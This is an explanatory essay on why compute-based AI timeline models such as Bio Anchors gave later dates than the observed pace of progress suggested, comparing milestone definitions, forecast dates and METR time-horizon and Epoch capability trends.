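# Why AI timeline models gave later dates than the observed pace of progress suggested

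## How a compute-based model produces a date

An AI timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone, usually the ability to do most of the work that people now do. Developers use far more computation each year to train their leading AI systems, and the systems improve as the computation increases. Compute-based models, one type of timeline model, use this trend to forecast a date. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that reaches the milestone, projects how much developers will have in each coming year, and takes the first year in which they have enough as the forecast date.

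The best-known example is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2019 and 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the industrial revolution. On its release, Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the specific estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, restated the original results as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050, the median.

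*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with betting correctly that AI would keep improving as developers scaled up training. It also finds her figures for spending and the price of computation close to what happened, but judges her date about twenty years too late. By then, on his reading, the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Nobody can call 2050 wrong yet, since it is still in the future. But if the premises were mostly sound and the date is badly off, the error lies in the steps between them, and looking for it requires knowing how the model produces a date.

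### Training compute, effective compute and the crossing formula

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on batches of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its answers. Each arithmetic operation in this process is a FLOP, and the total for a whole training run is the system's training compute. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A run of 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's.

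How much training compute a developer can use depends on its budget and on how many FLOP a dollar buys. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters call the yearly fall in the amount needed algorithmic progress, and a count of FLOP doesn't capture it. In the passage of her report that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra's main evidence for algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the landmark network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

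Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic gains in a single measure, by multiplying physical training compute by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if algorithms have become ten times more efficient since a base year of 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, because getting the same result with 2020 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP.

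The date now follows from a short calculation. Call the effective compute of today's largest training run C, and let it grow by a factor g every year, so that after t years it stands at C × g^t. Call the compute requirement R: the effective compute that the model assumes is needed to train an AI that reaches the milestone. Setting C × g^t equal to R and taking logarithms gives

**t = log10(R / C) / log10(g)**

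A compute-based model divides the distance to the milestone, in orders of magnitude, by the number of orders of magnitude that developers cover in a year. GPT-3 used 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Alexander gave 10^35 FLOP as the median estimate from Bio Anchors, which is 12 orders of magnitude higher. He later wrote that Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected a 3.6-fold improvement each year, or about 0.556 orders of magnitude (log10(3.6)). Dividing 12 by 0.556 gives 21.6 years, which puts the milestone at about 2042.

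The two quantities do not affect the date equally. At this speed a requirement ten times too high delays the crossing by only 1.8 years, and even a thousandfold error costs less than five and a half. Growth is another matter, because an error there repeats itself every year. If g is 2.5 instead of 3.6, the same 12 orders of magnitude take 30 years and the date slips to 2050. (Measured growth later came out well above 3.6, which moves the date the other way.)

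This explanation is simplified. It uses a single known requirement and a growth rate that never changes, whereas the actual models use a very wide range of possible requirements and growth that slows over time.

### Bio Anchors: the requirement

Cotra needed a definition of the milestone that she could tie to an amount of computation. She told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that she took "transformative" to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy, she asked when developers could afford to train a single model that would bring this about if people ran many copies of it. She acknowledged that several specialised systems might together bring it about sooner, and that shortages of data or suitable training environments might delay it.

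Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that amount at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, since a brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten FLOP. The weak point is the processing inside neurons, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would need more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. An artificial model would not have to do everything a brain does, which saves computation, but human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (her example was cameras and eyes). On balance, Cotra added one order of magnitude, for a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second.

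That is the compute needed to run the model. Older forecasts in the tradition of Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky considered only this compute and predicted human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, typically between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out a larger requirement, the compute needed to search for the program that makes such a computer intelligent. Most of her report deals with estimating that compute, which she did in six ways, the "anchors" of the title.

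Three of the six are the neural network anchors, which extrapolate from machine learning as it stood in 2020. A network that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters if it resembled the networks of that time. Trends in earlier training runs suggested that training that many parameters takes about 10^13 data points. If the model needs one second of experience per data point, training takes 10^16 × 10^13, or 10^29 FLOP; Cotra's own distributions centre nearer 10^30. If each data point takes longer, the compute required rises in proportion.

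Cotra calls this last quantity the effective horizon length. It is the amount of subjective time that each training example takes, where a subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. (This differs from the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task an AI can complete.) A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, while a model that plays StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. In evolution, the extreme case, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which takes years. Nobody knew where on this scale the training of a transformative model would fall, so Cotra split the possibilities into short horizons (one second to about 17 minutes), medium horizons (up to about 12 days) and long horizons (up to about 32 years). She was unwilling to extrapolate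 only from current practice, because horizons had been getting longer. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, while the systems that played Dota and StarCraft around 2020 had horizons of five to ten minutes.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for some 30 years performs about 10^24 FLOP in total, barely more than GPT-3 used, and Cotra adjusted this figure steeply upwards. The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to redo the whole search that produced the human brain. Cotra estimated the computation this would require by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the number of ancestors alive at any moment and by the computation of an average ancestor, which she took to be about that of a nematode worm. The genome anchor falls between the two. It assumes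 the brain's processing power, only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 7.5 × 10^8), and a very long horizon.

The medians here come from Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each weight is the probability Cotra gave to that anchor.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
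| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Epoch AI lists the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round, at 15% and 20% respectively. This makes no difference to the median, because in both versions the running total, starting from the anchor that needs the least compute, passes 50% within the medium-horizon row. A quick calculation can therefore reasonably use 10^35 in place of the whole distribution.

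Cotra acknowledged that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise. She first weighted all the anchors equally, which hardly moved the median but did change the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. She gave the lifetime and genome anchors less weight because neither resembled anything machine learning researchers were doing. She also reduced the probability of the lowest training costs, reasoning that if a transformative model had cost a million dollars to train in 2020, someone would surely have trained one already. She was not confident of that at tens of billions of dollars.

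### Bio Anchors: what developers can afford

The other half of the model forecasts the price of computation, spending on training, and algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and capped the total improvement at about six orders of magnitude from the 2020 level. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, up from a few million in 2020, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. For algorithms, she started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found and lengthened it to between two and three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark like image recognition but cannot yet do so for a transformative model. She capped this improvement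 too, at between one and five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor. She said she had spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

Multiplying these assumptions together shows what they imply for each year. The figures below use a starting value of 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, an algorithmic requirement that halves every 2.5 years, and an American GDP of $21 trillion that grows by 3% a year.

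| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 16 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 256 | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10^20 | 4,096 | 8.6 × 10^35 |

With these numbers, effective compute passes 10^35 in about 2046, four years after the date from the simple formula. Growth slows over time, which the single factor of 3.6 does not show. Effective compute grows almost sevenfold a year up to 2025 while spending catches up, about 2.5-fold a year until the early 2040s, and only 1.8-fold a year once spending has reached its ceiling. Cotra's own curves also start to flatten before they reach their limits, which presumably explains much of the remaining gap from her result.

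According to Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected early on that the model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would continue indefinitely. Cheaper hardware supplies only about 3.6 of the 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute that the model gains between 2020 and 2050, less than spending does. But without the hardware trend, effective compute stays below 10^35 for the rest of the century, even with the most generous ceiling on algorithms. So nostalgebraist was right that the date depends on Moore's law, but it depends as much on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve.

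Cotra's probability for a given year is the share of her distribution of compute requirements that lies at or below the effective compute developers can afford by then. She told Filan that the distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Even if effective compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, it would take almost 40 years to cross that range, which is why the probabilities spread over most of a century. Epoch AI's summary gives about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with the 10% mark at 2031 and the median at 2052.

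However, the model includes this uncertainty only for the requirement. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it uses fixed values for the price and algorithm halving times. A reader who doubted the algorithmic trend could change it by hand, but the published probabilities don't account for the chance that it is wrong.

The 2052 date is the median year in which somebody can afford the training run. Transformative AI might come later if data ran short, the models proved unreliable or research stalled, or earlier if a cheaper route turned up. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel and rounded the median to 2050. She called 2040 the most aggressive median she found plausible and 2080 the most conservative. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered hers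 the most informative forecast on the subject, but thought its many assumptions made it less reliable.

### The Takeoff Speeds model

In Bio Anchors, AI does not speed up its own development. Spending and research follow set curves however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, published in January 2023. His Takeoff Speeds model, also called the compute-centric framework, still measures an AI's capability by effective compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also keeps the requirement of about 10^35 FLOP for an AI that can do everything. It adds an intermediate milestone, an AI that could automate 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value. The milestone is based on what the AI is able to do, not on its actual use, because companies may take years to put a capable system to use.

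Davidson had to guess how much more training compute AI would need to perform all cognitive tasks than to perform 20% of them. The AI of the time, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, could perform very few, and the full requirement was 11 or 12 orders of magnitude higher, so the gap had to be smaller than that. He subtracted three more orders of magnitude because current systems seemed well short of 20%, which left an upper limit of nine. Brain size differs by less than one order of magnitude between people of very different ability, which suggests a small gap. He settled on a distribution from one to nine orders of magnitude, with values around four the most likely.

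Two feedback loops then act on the growth rate. One works through investment, which grows at roughly its existing pace until a "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp how much AI matters. After that, it grows as fast as munitions spending in wartime, or as the semiconductor industry in its fastest investment boom. Davidson put the wake-up at around 2034. By June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, Alexander thought that date was far too late, though he also doubted that such a gradual process has a single date.

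In the other loop, AI systems take over a growing share of the work of improving algorithms and chips, so effective compute rises faster. In one of Davidson's examples, which Alexander reproduces, 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI matches human researchers, the easy discoveries are gone and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training such an AI might take 10^32 FLOP over four months, which requires hardware capable of about 10^25 FLOP per second. If running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second, a tenth of that hardware can run 100 million copies. Together they would do 4 million researcher-years of work within weeks, and Davidson estimated about a month for the first doubling.

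Whether 100 million extra researchers would really be worth so much depends on what they would have to wait for. Training runs take months, and no amount of thought conjures up a chip factory. Davidson handled this with a standard tool of economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, in which one number, ρ, sets how well a plentiful input can replace a scarce one. With two inputs A and B of equal weight, output is

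**(½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. Below zero, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. Davidson used ρ = −0.5, which he thought fitted the most similar cases in economics. Suppose A is the work AI can do and B is the work it cannot, with equal weights and both starting at 1. If A grows without limit while B stays fixed, output approaches four times its starting level but never exceeds it. The equal weights are only illustrative, but this limit shows why the argument over bottlenecks matters. A second parameter reduces the return from many researchers working in parallel, since some discoveries have to wait for others.

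The full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, each with a range of values. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where visitors can change the inputs. Each simulation draws one value for every parameter and calculates how events would unfold. In the median case, going from 20% automation to 100% takes about three years. At a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take more than seven years. The feedback loops account for the shorter time.

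Alexander's 2023 and 2026 accounts both give 2043 as the median date for human-level AI in this original version. In Davidson's median scenario, AI becomes able to do much of the AI and chip research itself in roughly 2040, a few years before the median date for full human-level ability. Cotra also moved the median of her personal forecast to 2040 in 2022, partly because Davidson's work had persuaded her. When Alexander tried the interactive version, changing the compute requirement moved the date as expected, but the burst of rapid progress near the end was harder to remove. Extreme values for the bottleneck parameter or the one on parallel research removed it, but those values seemed to him out of line with what economists observe. The website's "conservative" preset also removed it, even after he returned those two parameters to their normal values, and he did not identify which other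 inputs were responsible.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 compute-based model, the Direct Approach, uses scaling laws instead of a comparison with the human brain. Scaling laws are regular curves that relate a language model's training compute to its average error in predicting the next word of a text. Some of that error can never be removed, because human writing is not fully predictable. The rest measures how far the model's output still differs from what people write. The smaller this remainder, the more text a perfect judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's.

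To set the compute requirement, a forecaster chooses a length of text that represents a demanding piece of intellectual work, such as a scientific paper, and estimates how small the remaining error must be for a machine-written text of that length to pass as human. The scaling law then gives the training compute needed to reduce the error that far. Projections of spending, hardware and algorithms give the date when a training run could meet that requirement.

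The result is an upper bound on the compute required. A model whose papers nobody can tell from a scientist's could presumably do the scientist's work, at least so far as the work consists of writing. But imitating people that closely means reproducing all their habits of phrasing, many of which are useless for the job. Developers may well find a way to train a system with less compute that does good research without passing for a human author, in which case the milestone would arrive before projected compute reaches the bound. Because the bound applies only to compute, the true date can still be later than the timeline model's date if effective compute grows more slowly than projected, or if the scaling law breaks down above the range researchers have tested.

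## Putting the model's date and the observed pace in the same terms

Bio Anchors gives a date for one distant event. The observers who thought AI was moving faster than this date implied were looking at how much each year's systems improved on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The model does not link test scores to amounts of compute such as 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP, so someone who sees a new system double the previous best score on a coding test cannot use it to tell whether that result is early, late or on schedule.

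Cotra admitted in 2022 that she was unsure what her forecast implied for the next few years, because she had based it on comparisons with brains. For example, a system might have as much processing power as a mouse's brain, but nobody knows how well a mouse would write code if breeders had selected mice for programming over thousands of years. She had not followed particular AI abilities closely and would have deferred to experienced forecasters on them. When scores on several benchmarks then rose faster than forecasters had predicted, she took this as some reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but could not say how strong a reason.

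Before calling the difference between two dates a gap, one should check that both refer to the same milestone, were forecast at about the same time, and rest on the same conditions. Many apparent disagreements about AI timelines involve dates that differ in at least one of these ways.

### The same milestone

The wording of a milestone can change the forecast date by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 when it was defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it was defined as machines that could take over every occupation. The dates were 69 years apart even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The answers also shifted depending on whether respondents were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability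 and asked for a year.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, has two questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly what people can. The easier question, on "weakly general AI", is when one system will pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well in the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question is when a system will pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, get high marks across many academic subjects, solve difficult programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a model car. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

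The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists, sets an even higher bar for AGI. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts therefore gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median must be later.

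The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead defines its milestones by the work AI takes over inside an AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say a company has an automated coder when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached roughly when a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than go without AI researchers, even if the humans were the best in the world. Their top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

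| Milestone | Whose forecast | Made in | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | During 2027 |
| General AI, harder question | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
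| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Transformative AI | Cotra | 2020 | 2050 |
| Transformative AI | Cotra | 2022 | 2040 |
| Machines better at every task | Survey of AI academics | 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines able to take over every occupation | Survey of AI academics | 2023 | 2116 |

Mid-2028 is the date for an automated coder, which could replace a company's programmers, while Bio Anchors' 2050 is the date for AI that transforms the world economy. That transformation would come later, so the comparable gap is smaller than 22 years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything, would follow the automated coder within one year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. That leaves a 40% chance that it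 takes longer, and even superintelligence would need some time to multiply economic growth by ten.

Cotra's forecast moved partly for this reason. In 2020 she pictured transformative AI coming from a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 her definition of transformative AI hadn't changed, but she thought a model that could automate most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough to bring it about. If the field still needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems doing this work made progress ten times faster, the AI scientist would arrive in one year. Cotra listed this lower bar first among her reasons for a shorter timeline, which she ranked roughly by importance. She did not say how much each reason contributed to the ten-year move from 2050 to 2040.

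Commentators often overlook these distinctions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He means AI good enough at AI research to build a better AI, which then builds a better one in turn. That is close to the superhuman AI researcher but far from the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz devotes a section of his November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* to this problem, under the heading "Time Until What?"

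But different definitions don't explain the whole gap. The top-expert-dominating AI of Lifland and colleagues is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, since it has to beat the best experts rather than nine out of ten professionals. Yet the forecasters give it a one-third to two-thirds chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert expects the easier milestone in 2050. Even with the definitions matched as closely as possible, the forecasts differ by more than twenty years.

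### The same date and the same conditions

Forecasts go out of date quickly. The table puts the automated coder later than the superhuman AI researcher because the two forecasts were made seven months apart. Coding is easier to automate than AI research, and the AI Futures Project expects the automated coder to come first. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, still put the median for the superhuman AI researcher at about the end of 2028. Less than three months later, all the authors expected it in 2027.

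Their biggest reason was a report METR published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, a claim that needs separate examination. The group's simple extrapolations then gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model, restricted to simulations that matched the November estimate, gave February 2027. Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

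Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience within weeks. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called this forecast much too conservative, because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

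If a forecaster can revise that much between January and March, comparing a model from 2020 with impressions from 2026 confuses whether the model's method was poor with whether its numbers are merely old. Epoch AI's GATE, a later model that sets its compute requirement by the same method as Bio Anchors, gives 2034 with its median settings. Using the newer model narrows the gap between 2050 and the late 2020s by 16 years.

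The forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. In Bio Anchors, Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt normal progress, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may fail. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If governments or companies do slow AI down and the superhuman researcher arrives in 2031, the November forecast will not have been wrong on its own terms. The institute's question does not exclude a slowdown, so its experts should have allowed for regulation, but only a very long pause would explain a difference of twenty years.

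A less obvious condition is whether the system must be public. Metaculus's harder question requires a publicly announced system, while the AI Futures Project's milestones happen inside a company, possibly months before outsiders learn of them. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, so outside observers were judging its progress from older systems.

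### How fast METR's time horizon has grown

With the dates sorted out, the other half of the comparison is the pace itself. The most widely cited measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the same tasks while it records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each system's results. If a task takes a person time t, the fitted chance that the AI succeeds has the form

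**p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, and METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it mean that each task of that length is a coin toss. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

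In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update. Planned Obsolescence gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
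| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours.

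The observed pace depends on the start date. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

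Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, the same factor by which the horizon grew. This match does not show that AI was progressing as they had forecast, because the horizon is measured in hours of human work and effective compute is measured in FLOP. The match would be meaningful only if a tenfold increase in effective compute always produced a tenfold increase in the horizon, and neither forecaster assumed that.

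The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old suite and is 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) with the new one. Switching suites raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper even though the systems hadn't changed.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. The leading systems' horizons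 passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so some of the rapid growth in 2024 may be due to the uneven scale.

One can test this by measuring growth only after the easy stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year apart, the horizon went from 1 hour to 12, doubling roughly every 100 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the horizon doubled about every 150 days, still faster than the trend since 2019. Fithian's result weakens the case for a sudden jump in 2024, but growth over the following two years was still rapid.

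Soon afterwards the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the newest systems. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. METR needs tasks that a system fails in order to place it on the scale, and without enough of them the upper end of the interval rises sharply. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact.

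Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph covers only software tasks and counts a 50% success rate as success, when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. At an 80% success rate, the models' horizons are still well below the longest tasks in the suite. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that horizons vary widely between fields. It also finds that the 80% horizon, though much shorter, has grown at a very similar rate. Marcus's objection therefore applies more to how capable AI is at a given moment than to how fast it is improving.

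METR published a harder set of tests on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Results were worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The pace of improvement on checkable tasks does not show how far success on them carries over to useful work.

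### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster can turn this trend into a date by choosing the horizon at which the milestone arrives. The original version of the AI Futures Project's model dated the automated coder this way, adjusting for changes in investment and for help from AI itself. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

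Suppose for simplicity that the requirement is a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching it from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 takes a 167-fold increase, or about 7.4 doublings. That would take two and a half years, until August 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than four years, until mid-2030, at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. Tripling the requirement would add only about six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. Kokotajlo's stricter 80% criterion would make all of these dates somewhat later, since AI reaches a given horizon at 80% success later than at 50%.

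The arithmetic is easy, but the time horizon required for an automated coder is a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon is enough. Cotra has raised a related doubt about very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that takes one programmer a year can usually be split into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up. She didn't expect this to work completely, because someone still has to understand how the pieces fit together.

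### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that doesn't depend on human working times. It combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, which lets Epoch AI compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

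In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one was about 8. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, appeared that same year and are one possible cause. Epoch AI later calculated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to the start of September 2026. On this index, progress in publicly known AI sped up once, in 2024, and has continued at roughly the same pace since.

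That fits with an exponentially growing time horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which have scores on both scales, the ECI rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled almost six times, or about once every four points, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to steady doubling of the horizon. At that rate, Astra's score of 167 would correspond to a horizon of about 60 hours, but this extrapolates well beyond what METR's suite could measure and is subject to the unevenness that Fithian found. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of November 2026, argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

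METR's report on Anthropic points to a further acceleration. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR found that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline period falls almost entirely after the April 2024 speed-up, so this would be a second one.

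Epoch AI's steady trend doesn't contradict this, because METR also counted unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. But those models come from a single company, and a company can speed up by catching up with its rivals without moving the frontier any faster.

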